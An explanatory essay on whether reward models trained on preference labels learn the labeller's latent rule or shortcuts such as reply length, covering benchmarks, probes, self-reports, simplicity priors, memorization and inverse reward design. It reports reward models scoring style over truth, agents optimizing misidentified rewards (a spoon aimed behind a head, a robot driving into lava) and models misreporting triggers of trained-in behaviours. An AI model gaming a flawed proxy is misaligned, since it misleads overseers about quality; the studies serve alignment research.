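# Do models trained on case-by-case preference labels learn the rule behind them?

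## Preference labels, hidden rules and how to tell whether a learner has one

Preference learning methods train a machine-learning system on people's judgements of particular cases. Each recorded judgement is called a label. Most commonly, a person reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. Chatbot developers rely on such judgements because tact or helpfulness is easier to recognise in a reply than to define. If the labeller judges by a compact principle that the training data never states, that principle is the latent rule behind the labels.

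Preference labels show how a rule applies to a finite set of cases, and other rules could produce the same labels. A model trained on them could learn the rule, memorize the cases, or learn a different rule that also fits. It may be impossible to tell which has happened until the model is tested on cases unlike those in its training data.

### How labels become a score

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's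 weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

RLHF is now one of several stages in building a chatbot. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Both methods raise the same question about what the system learns from the pairs.

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Its builders add one small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a score. Labels are choices and not scores, though, so the builders need an assumption to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

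P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is about 0.05 for a pair that the model gets right with a lead of 3, and about 3.05 for one that it gets wrong by the same margin.

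The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply to a given request changes nothing. It also doesn't show why one reply scores higher, and more labels of the same kind may not reveal the reason. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, and that a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related to it.

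### A labeller who picks the truthful reply

Suppose a labeller compares 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one truthful and one false reply. The labeller means to pick the truthful reply every time but picks the false one in 5% of pairs through inattention. The truthful reply is also the longer one in 900 of the pairs. The data include only the replies and the labels, not whether the labeller chose based on truth or length.

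The same coincidence occurs in a milder form in real data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer reply is chosen 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets.

A learner could learn the latent rule, "prefer the truthful reply", from these labels. A reward model that learned it would score the truthful reply about 2.9 points above the false one, whatever their lengths, because the labeller makes a mistake 5% of the time and sigmoid(2.9) is roughly 95%.

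It could instead acquire a lookup table: 1,000 stored answers, slips included, and nothing to go on for pair 1,001.

Or it could learn a shortcut, a feature that matches the labels in training but isn't the reason for them. "Prefer the longer reply" agrees with 860 of the labels if the slips are spread evenly. These include 855 where the labeller chose a longer truthful reply and 5 where a slip favoured a longer false one.

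The remaining possibility is that the learner has different habits for different subjects. It might favour the reply that names a dose on medical questions, the one with dates on history questions, and the one that shows its working on arithmetic questions. Each habit works well within its subject, but none depends on whether the reply is true.

| What the learner acquired | Agreement with the training labels | Agreement with labels on new pairs of the same kind | How often it picks a short truthful reply over a long false one |
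|---|---|---|---|
| Latent rule | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Lookup table | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Shortcut (length) | 86% | 86% | 0% |
| Patchwork | high | high on familiar topics | depends on the topic |

A trained network need not be any of these pure types. A reward model might give 2 points for truth and 1 for length. It would then prefer a long truthful reply to a short false one with probability 95%, and a short truthful reply to a long false one with probability 73%. Such a model has both the rule and the shortcut, with twice the weight on the rule. Another might apply the rule and store the fifty slips as exceptions. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that real reward models seem to mix storage with habits.

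A patchwork with only one patch is a rule, and as patches are added it gradually becomes a lookup table. One way to place a learner on this range is by description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and the data it leaves unexplained. Description length works less well for separating the latent rule from the shortcut, since "prefer the longer reply" is at least as compact as "prefer the truthful one". So it is often better to ask how much of a learner's behaviour each candidate hypothesis accounts for, and on which cases.

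### Accuracy on held-out cases

The usual check is to set some labelled pairs aside before training and measure how often the learner agrees with their labels afterwards. This detects a lookup table, which can only guess on pairs it hasn't seen, but it is poor at detecting a shortcut, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same coincidences.

The example shows how poorly held-out accuracy separates the two learners. The latent rule scores 95% on held-out labels and the length shortcut scores 86%. Someone who knew that the labeller slips exactly 5% of the time would notice that the shortcut falls nine points short. With real labellers nobody knows the slip rate, and 86% looks like a decent model of slightly noisy people. The gap also shrinks as truthful replies are more often the longer ones. If they were longer in 98% of pairs, the two learners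 would disagree on about four pairs in a held-out set of 200. If they were always longer, the learners would never disagree, however many pairs were held out.

Training does penalize the shortcut on the hundred pairs where the truthful reply is shorter. But length is much easier to compute than truth, and a learner that is bad at detecting truth can get most pairs right by using length.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in simulated robots. They knew the true reward because they had used it to generate the labels. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth. A reward function learned from 52,326 labelled pairs agreed with 97.6% of the held-out labels. In most of the training runs the spoon had approached from the front, and the learned reward depended on the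 signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. A spoon behind the person's head therefore scored better than a spoon at the mouth. Robots trained on this reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for robots trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the held-out accuracy was 92.8% and the success rate was 1.3%.

Tien and colleagues could also rule out a failure of the reinforcement learning step. The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the good, so the robots were optimizing those rewards quite competently.

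The same problem occurs outside preference learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes predictors that have the same held-out performance but behave very differently in real use. A training procedure that responds only to held-out performance produces an arbitrary one of these predictors.

### Diagnostic cases

A diagnostic case is one where two rules that both fit the training labels give different answers. For the labeller's 1,000 pairs, the obvious diagnostic case is a choice between a short truthful reply and a long false one.

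Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* from pairs like this. For its chat questions, a language model wrote a correct reply and a version with a factual error, and human annotators checked both. The model then rewrote each reply in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The correct reply has the richer style in "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in "Normal" ones, and the incorrect reply has the richer style in "Hard" ones. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

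A learner that looked only at style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that had learned the latent rule would score the same on Easy, Hard and the middle set, where style is held equal. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on a public preference dataset scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on the middle set and 42.4% on Hard, so it used a mix of the two, with style counting heavily. It still picked the wrong reply about three times in ten on the middle set, so part of its trouble on Hard is that it cannot reliably tell true from false.

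Results like these are common, but training on preference labels does not always produce them. Five reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) examined in *BiasReducer* averaged 52.5% on the Hard pairs before any correction, which is about chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists a model with 70 billion parameters that falls from 92.1% on Easy to 54.0% on Hard. The best model in the same comparison, which is far smaller and was trained on many millions of carefully filtered pairs, falls only from 97.6% to 93.5%.

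Even a good Hard score is limited evidence, because diagnostic cases distinguish only between the rival rules that their designer thought of. A learner that no longer favours length may now favour some other feature, or may penalize length instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, with the correct answer in a concise and a wordy version. An older model rewarded wordiness. Several newer models, whose developers had worked to remove that bias, penalized wordiness and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

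Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score on a fixed set of pairs can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another feature. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a language model's replies, but the replies also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. These problems were visible only in what the language model wrote after training with the altered reward.

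### Probes of internal representations

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while reading a text. If the probe can distinguish truthful replies from false ones, the hidden states carry information about truth.

The main weakness of the test is that it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. A reward model built on a language model may carry information about truth from before any training on preference labels, and still base its scores on length. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, probed a language model whose weights were kept fixed and which had not been made into a reward model. The probes picked the reply that a person had preferred in 61–65% of pairs, against 52% for always picking the longer one. The model therefore held some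 information about preference without any reward training.

Probes are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Kirin's study had reported 95.2% accuracy, but its classifier tended to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. With the order reversed, accuracy fell to 19%.

The choice of baseline can matter as much. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a language model to write recipes without five common ingredients, then probed its internal states to predict which of the five it would leave out of a given dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, but guesses based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient overall were right 77.4% of the time.

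Stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden states and checking whether the score changes. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's hidden states that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, and removed it. This narrowed the gap between the model's accuracy on the two kinds of answer, which is good evidence that the model had been using the direction. A probe's accuracy alone could not have shown this.

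### The model's own statement

One can also ask the model what rule it follows, but only if it writes text. A standard reward model returns only a number. Even a model that writes text can give a plausible answer without having learned the rule from the labels. A language model that has never seen the labeller's 1,000 pairs would probably say that truthful replies are better than long ones, because that is the sensible answer.

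Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoided this problem by making the rules arbitrary. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights on five attributes of some product, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They trained the model only on choices between two products, made according to these hidden weights. They then estimated the weights behind the model's new choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state them. Partway through training, the weights behind the choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights but only at about 0.25 with the stated ones. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked the model to state any weights.

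The model followed the rule for much of training without being able to report it. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well, but the same training never made their statements of the rule accurate. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't learned one.

The wording of the question also matters. Agarwal's recipe models left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. When Agarwal asked them to list what they would avoid that a traditional chef would use, they named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average. But when asked which ingredients they would use in a particular dish, the models gave answers that predicted their recipes 87.8% of the time, better than the best probe.

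A learner's statement of its own rule can also be half right. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested ways of getting models to describe behaviour they had picked up in training. The models often named the behaviour correctly, such as switching to French, but made up the condition that triggers it. Similarly, a learner that favours truthful replies only when they are long might report the preference for truth but get the condition wrong.

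## Why a learner may prefer a short rule to a list of cases

A lookup table fits the labeller's 1,000 pairs better than the rule "prefer the truthful reply" does, because the table also reproduces the labeller's fifty mistakes. Better fit therefore can't explain why a learner ends up with the rule. The usual explanation is that the learner favours short descriptions from the start. That preference is an assumption about the world, and nothing can learn from cases without some assumption of this sort.

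### When every labelling is equally likely

If each of ten pairs is labelled "first" or "second", there are 1,024 ways to label all ten. Suppose these labellings are equally likely and a learner sees the labels of nine pairs. Only two labellings match those nine labels, and they give opposite answers for the tenth pair. The learner therefore has a 50% chance of guessing the tenth label correctly, whatever the nine labels were and whatever method it uses.

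Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the general form. If every function from cases to labels is equally likely, then for any learning algorithm and any set of training cases:

expected error on unseen cases = (|Y| − 1) / |Y|

Here |Y| is the number of possible labels, so with two labels the error is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 even if the learner has seen 999 labels out of 1,000.

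Lattimore and Hutter reject the premise of such no-free-lunch theorems, which people often cite as evidence that no general-purpose learner can exist. The premise is that every possible labelling is equally likely. If we assumed the same about the colour of the sky, then after a thousand years of blue, green would be just as likely as blue tomorrow. Almost all possible labellings have no pattern, so a learner that gives them equal weight is nearly certain in advance that there is nothing to learn.

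A learner cannot identify the rule from the labels alone, because any finite set of labels fits infinitely many rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, if a labeller chose the truthful reply in all 1,000 pairs, the rule "prefer the truthful reply up to pair 1,000 and the false one after that" fits the data exactly as well as "prefer the truthful reply". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, note that a learning algorithm therefore has to restrict or rank its hypotheses in a way that the data do not determine.

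### Weighting rules by their length

One way to rank hypotheses is by how many bits it takes to write them down. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and p is a program written in binary. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits.

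A simplicity prior gives weight 2^(−K) to a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe, so each extra bit halves the weight but never reduces it to zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours the simplest theory, and the older advice of Epicurus to keep every theory that fits.

This breaks the tie in the ten-pair example. Suppose the truthful reply won in all nine labelled pairs. One of the two remaining labellings continues the pattern, so the rule alone describes it. Describing the other also requires a note that the tenth pair is an exception. Naming one pair out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so the second labelling gets at most about a tenth of the first one's weight.

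How much a preference for short rules helps depends on the problem. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with a prior that favors simplicity, some algorithm beats chance on unseen cases, but they call the result extremely weak because it doesn't show by how much. They expect large gains only when the labels have a short description and the training cases are varied. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone cannot separate a person's values from the person's mistakes.

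How short a rule is also depends on the language it is written in. Moving from one universal computer to another changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. With enough data the constant stops mattering. But for any string, one can design a computer on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter set such computers aside as unnatural, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Goodman's example has the same difficulty, because in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" needs a date in its definition. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that there is no fact, independent of the encoding, about which individual hypotheses are simple.

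### The labeller's pairs in bits

The comparison between rule, shortcut and list becomes concrete if one counts bits. To describe the labels with a rule, state the rule and then list the pairs where it fails. The replies count as given, so only the labels need describing. If a fraction e of n labels are exceptions, an efficient code needs about n × H(e) bits for them, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

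H is 0 when there are no exceptions and 1 when the rule is no better than a coin flip. Suppose the truth rule takes 120 bits to state and the length rule takes 60. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others.

| Description of 1,000 labels | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every label | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truth rule, 5% exceptions | 120 | 286 | 406 |
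| Length rule, 15% exceptions | 60 | 610 | 670 |
| Length rule, 6% exceptions | 60 | 327 | 387 |
| Truth rule, 35% exceptions | 120 | 934 | 1,054 |

With 5% slips, the truth rule takes fewer than half as many bits to describe the labels as the list does. This total also corresponds to a probability. The rule has a prior weight of 2^(−120), and a labeller who follows it with 5% slips produces these exact labels with probability of about 2^(−286), so the product is about 2^(−406). A learner with a simplicity prior therefore gives the highest posterior probability to the hypothesis with the shortest total description.

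In the labeller's data, the length rule misses about 15% of the labels and clearly loses to the truth rule. But if the truthful reply were the longer one in about 99% of pairs, the length rule would miss only 6% of the labels and take 387 bits, 19 fewer than the truth rule. Each bit doubles the odds, so an ideal learner with this prior would favour the length rule by about half a million to one, even though it fits the labels slightly worse.

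More labels of the same kind would slowly correct this. The length rule needs about 0.04 more bits per label to encode exceptions, so its 60-bit advantage lasts for about 1,460 labels. The advantage shrinks because the truthful reply is shorter in about eleven of every thousand pairs. Without such pairs, it would stay at 60 bits no matter how many labels were added.

Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme case. There are sixteen strings of four binary digits, and the label of each is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If a coin toss decides which strings the learner sees, the simplest rule that fits is very likely the right one.

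In some settings, there is reason to distrust simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems engineers have failed to solve for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a trivial solution that works is probably a shortcut. One of its proposals is to train a deliberately weak network on the same data. If the weak network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut.

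Noise reduces how much a rule shortens the description of the labels. In the last row of the table, the labeller goes against the truth rule in 35% of pairs, and disagreement among real labellers can approach that rate. The rule then saves only about 0.07 bits per label, so it takes about 1,800 labels to save the 120 bits needed to state the rule. With fewer labels, the plain list is the shorter description, even though the labeller really is following the rule.

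### Neural networks can do either

These calculations describe an ideal learner. A neural network adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its errors, and nothing in that procedure measures the length of a rule. Networks also have more than enough capacity to memorize the individual cases.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this with CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the labels with random ones and kept the same training settings. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned every random label, but scored 9.8% on new photographs, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored 86–89% on new photographs. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small factor.

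When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and the error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks learned whatever pattern was left and memorized the random labels.

A network that can memorize random labels could also have memorized the true ones, so its capacity cannot explain why it found a pattern. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the explanation in untrained networks. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They set its weights at random up to ten billion times and tallied the resulting functions.

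If all functions were equally likely, hardly any would turn up twice. In fact some came up very often, and every common one was simple, in the sense that its list of 128 outputs compressed well. The frequencies fit an upper bound with the same shape as the simplicity prior:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

The constants a and b do not depend on the function f. Since nobody can compute K exactly, they used a compression-based estimate. They found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images.

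This shows what networks tend to compute before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend it to trained networks by assuming that training is roughly equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data. They also could not vary the bias, so some other property of the networks could explain their good performance.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of networks' bias toward simple functions by changing the size of their random starting weights. Larger weights weaken the bias in networks with a particular activation function. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance on the test half. When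 the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias made far fewer test errors than those with a weak bias. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. It still failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a weight of 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. If the weights fall off any more slowly, complex functions get most of the total weight.

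Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be from the bias and the data alone, which makes it less likely that the larger starting weights harmed the networks in some other way. The same trend appeared on two standard image datasets. These results are good evidence about small classifiers trained from scratch. For large models such as GPT-4, Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

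### What a simplicity bias guarantees

A bias to simple functions helps if the target is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem from the PAC-Bayes family to put a number on this. Consider a learner that picks among the hypotheses that fit all m training labels, in proportion to their prior weight. Then

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ) ] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the expected error on new cases, P(U) is the total prior weight of all hypotheses that fit, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

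If the labeller makes no mistakes, the 120-bit truth rule fits all 1,000 labels. P(U) is then at least 2^(−120), and with 95% confidence the error is at most about 9%. If the prior is instead spread evenly over all labellings, P(U) is 2^(−1000) and the bound is about 51%, which is useless. These bounds express the earlier contrast between the simplicity prior and the no-free-lunch assumption as limits on error.

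Like a held-out test, the theorem covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases. If the truthful reply were always the longer one, the 60-bit length rule would fit too, and it would lower the bound to about 5%. The guarantee is therefore at least as strong for a learner that uses the length rule as for one that uses the latent rule.

The theorem also holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data. A prior that put much of its weight on a complicated rule would give the same guarantee when that rule fitted the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about classical learning theory, whose guarantees depend on how flexible a whole class of models is. A small, inflexible class can consist entirely of complicated models. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but are too flexible for the classical guarantees to apply. Sterkenburg and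 colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good performance on new cases.

I think of the network experiments as evidence about this missing link.

They suggest that many real tasks happen to have the kind of simple solution that networks tend to learn. Whether preference labels do too depends on how people judge, so theorems about learning can't settle it.

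### Cases worth memorizing

A short rule is not always the most accurate thing to learn. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner has to memorize some labels to reach the best possible accuracy on realistic data. Such data have a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones, each of which may appear only once in training.

Suppose one of the labeller's pairs is about Icelandic grammar, and the learner's general habits give the wrong answer on it. The label could be a mistake, in which case storing it is useless, or it could be the learner's only example of a rare kind of request, in which case storing it will help with the next one. The learner can't tell which from a single example. Rare kinds of request together make up a noticeable share of future cases, so a learner that ignores every label that doesn't fit its habits loses accuracy. *Don't Forget!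 Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies that support this account.

Memorization of this kind differs from a pure lookup table because the stored case affects the answers to similar cases. It also fits the bit counts, since naming one pair out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which is worthwhile for an exception that recurs but not for a labeling mistake. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, "birds fly" remains a good short rule despite penguins, and each kind of exception adds to its length.

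### Whether rules or cases come first

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) measured when models pick up a rule and when they start to copy single training examples. They trained models to generate patterns of 36 black or white cells, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black cells. Since the researchers knew every valid pattern, they could count how many outputs obeyed the rule and how many were copies.

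Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, learned the rule before they began copying training patterns. With groups of two cells, over 90% of the outputs were valid after about 1,000 training steps. Groups of three took about 10,000 steps and groups of four about 100,000. Copying began after about 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of training patterns, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 patterns. This timing hardly depended on the rule.

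A model may therefore start copying its training examples before it learns a hard rule. No model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps, and the valid patterns that did appear were copies. More data helped by delaying the copying. For groups of six, models failed to learn the rule from 2,048 patterns but learned it from 4,096. This matches the bit counts, since each new case lengthens the list but not the rule.

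The models produced new valid patterns mostly by recombining groups they had memorized. With groups of three, only four groups are valid, so the models may have learned a very short list rather than a rule. They also learned another rule, "exactly K black cells in the whole pattern", about as fast as the easiest even-number rule. Both rules are short in English, but the even-number rule becomes nearly impossible for these networks to learn as the groups grow. Their preference for short rules is therefore not a preference for rules that are short in English.

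GPT-style models, which generate the cells one at a time, also learned the rule before copying, but began copying much sooner. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024) found a similar difference in an earlier experiment with visual puzzles, reported in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*. They trained both types of model on puzzles that followed 40 rules, and the models learned the rules only with around a thousand or more examples per rule. One GPT-style model copied 14.9% of its puzzle rows from the training data, while a diffusion model copied none in 800,000 puzzles.

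Memorization can also damage what a model has already learned. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) describes models that at first generate examples of common and rare rules in roughly the right proportions. As they start to memorize, they generate too many examples of the common rule and too few of the rarer ones. Memorization may be necessary for rare cases, as Feldman argued, but in these models it made rare rules appear less often.

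In language models trained on ordinary text, the order is less clear. Eichin and colleagues used snapshots of the Pythia models from throughout training to study passages that the finished model could continue word for word. Less than a tenth of the way through training, a model with a billion weights already predicted over 80% of the tokens in these passages, almost twice the share for comparable passages that it never memorized. Its score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same point. The model therefore did much of its memorizing while it was learning basic grammar, or even before.

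Repetition explains part of the difference. In the cell-pattern experiments, when the model started copying depended on how often it had trained on each example, and some passages in Pythia's training text occur many times. But the models also memorized passages that occur five times or fewer. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text tended to overwrite the frequent passages, so those needed repetition, but left the rare ones mostly intact. A model can evidently store some cases early, while it is still learning rules.

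### What is short for a pretrained model

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. A reward model built on a language model starts with everything that model has learned from text, which changes what counts as a short rule. The relevant quantity is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it also receives y as input:

K(x|y) = min { length(p) : U(y, p) = x }

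Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a long, complicated sequence that repeats. Its description is long, but someone who already has one copy needs only a very short instruction to repeat it.

The figure of 120 bits for the truth rule makes sense only for a model that can already tell many true statements from false ones. The labels then only need to identify which of the model's existing concepts the labeller is using. A learner that started from nothing would have to work out enough medicine, history and arithmetic to tell true replies from false ones. Describing all that takes far more than 1,000 bits, so with 1,000 labels the list of cases would always be shorter. For the length rule, the same learner would need only a way to count words.

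But pretraining makes many other rules short too. A language model has concepts for confidence, politeness, flattery and agreement with the person asking, and "prefer the more confident reply" may take no more bits than "prefer the truthful one". Pretraining therefore makes it possible to learn the latent rule from a modest number of labels, but it does the same for shortcuts much subtler than length. Nobody can compute K(x|y) exactly, so finding the order of these rules for a given model requires experiments on that model.

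## How labels count as evidence for a rule, and inverse reward design

A simplicity prior ranks rules before the learner sees any labels. To learn from labels, the learner also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that the labeller would have given these labels if a particular rule were true. The bit counts for the 1,000 pairs used a simple likelihood, in which the labeller followed the rule but made mistakes in 5% of cases. The process that produces real labels is more complicated, and a learner with a wrong model of that process can infer the wrong rule.

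### Two ways to read a specification

A specification can be read literally, as applying everywhere, including in situations its writer never thought about. It can also be read as evidence, on the assumption that the writer chose it because it worked in the cases they had in mind. It is then good evidence about those cases and weak evidence about others.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalizes grass. This is a proxy reward, the function a designer writes down as opposed to the one she has in mind. Alice would want the robot to avoid lava, but there is none where she tests it, and her function doesn't mention it. If the robot later reaches some lava,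 on the literal reading lava has whatever value the function happens to output, and the robot may drive straight in. On the evidential reading, the missing penalty is very weak evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava, because she had no reason to include one.

People interpret each other in the second way all the time. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

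A preference label specifies far less than a reward function does, but it can be read in the same two ways. A learner can take the labeller's 1,000 labels literally, as a lookup table, or treat each one as evidence, a choice the labeller made for a reason. In the second case, the learner has to work out which reasons would make those choices likely.

### The inference

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the intended reward from the proxy and the environment the designer wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each route by a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava, and take the reward to be a weighted sum w·φ. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true reward in the training environment:

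P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp( β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)] )

Here w̃ stands for the proxy weights, w\* for the true weights, M for the training environment, and ξ for the route the robot takes in M when it optimizes w̃. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. If β is 0, she writes them at random, so they carry no information. If β is large, she almost always writes one that produces the best available behaviour.

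Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w\*) · exp( β · w\*·φ̃ ) / Z(w\*)

φ̃ is the average of the features over the routes that the proxy produces, and Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy Alice could have written.

For example, suppose the robot can reach the gold over six squares of dirt, or over two of dirt and two of grass. Each dirt square loses 1 point, and Alice writes a penalty of 3 points for each grass square. The robot takes the dirt route, which loses 6 points instead of 8. Any grass penalty above 2 would have produced the same route, so a proxy of 3 and a proxy of 30 are exactly the same evidence.

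Suppose that β is 1 and that half of the proxies Alice could have written lead to each route. If the true cost of grass is 5, the dirt route is 6 points better than the other, and the chance that she writes a proxy leading to it is sigmoid(6), or 99.8%. If the true cost is 1, the dirt route is 2 points worse and the chance is 12%. Her proxy therefore multiplies the odds that the cost is 5 rather than 1 by about eight. It hardly distinguishes 5 from 50, because at either cost she would almost certainly write a proxy leading to the dirt route. The learner becomes fairly sure that grass costs more than 2 but learns almost nothing about how much more.

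Without Z, the best explanation of any proxy would be a set of true weights that gives a high reward to every route. Z prevents this by comparing the proxy Alice wrote with the ones she could have written. Z is also the hard part of the calculation, because there may be infinitely many possible proxies and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up the terms for only a random sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy as if Alice had demonstrated the resulting route β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, an established way to infer rewards from demonstrated behaviour.

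Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that preference labels and proxy rewards fit one formula. In both cases a person picks an option c from a set C:

P(c | r, C) = exp( β·r(c) ) / Σ exp( β·r(c′) ), summed over every c′ in C

If C holds two replies and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If C holds every proxy a designer could write, each valued by the behaviour it leads to, it is the likelihood of inverse reward design. Switching a robot off also fits this form, as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. The learner has to know what the options were. In a comparison, they are the two replies shown to the labeller, but with a proxy or a demonstration the learner has to guess them, and a wrong guess distorts the inference.

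### Lava and the worst case

No route on Alice's training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever proxy she writes. The true weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10. The robot now faces a new map, where it can take a direct route over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over eight squares of dirt.

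| True weight on lava | Reward of direct route | Reward of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | +7 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −13 | −8 |

Even a robot that is uncertain about the reward still drives through the lava if it maximizes expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples weights from the posterior and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples, which is the detour around the lava.

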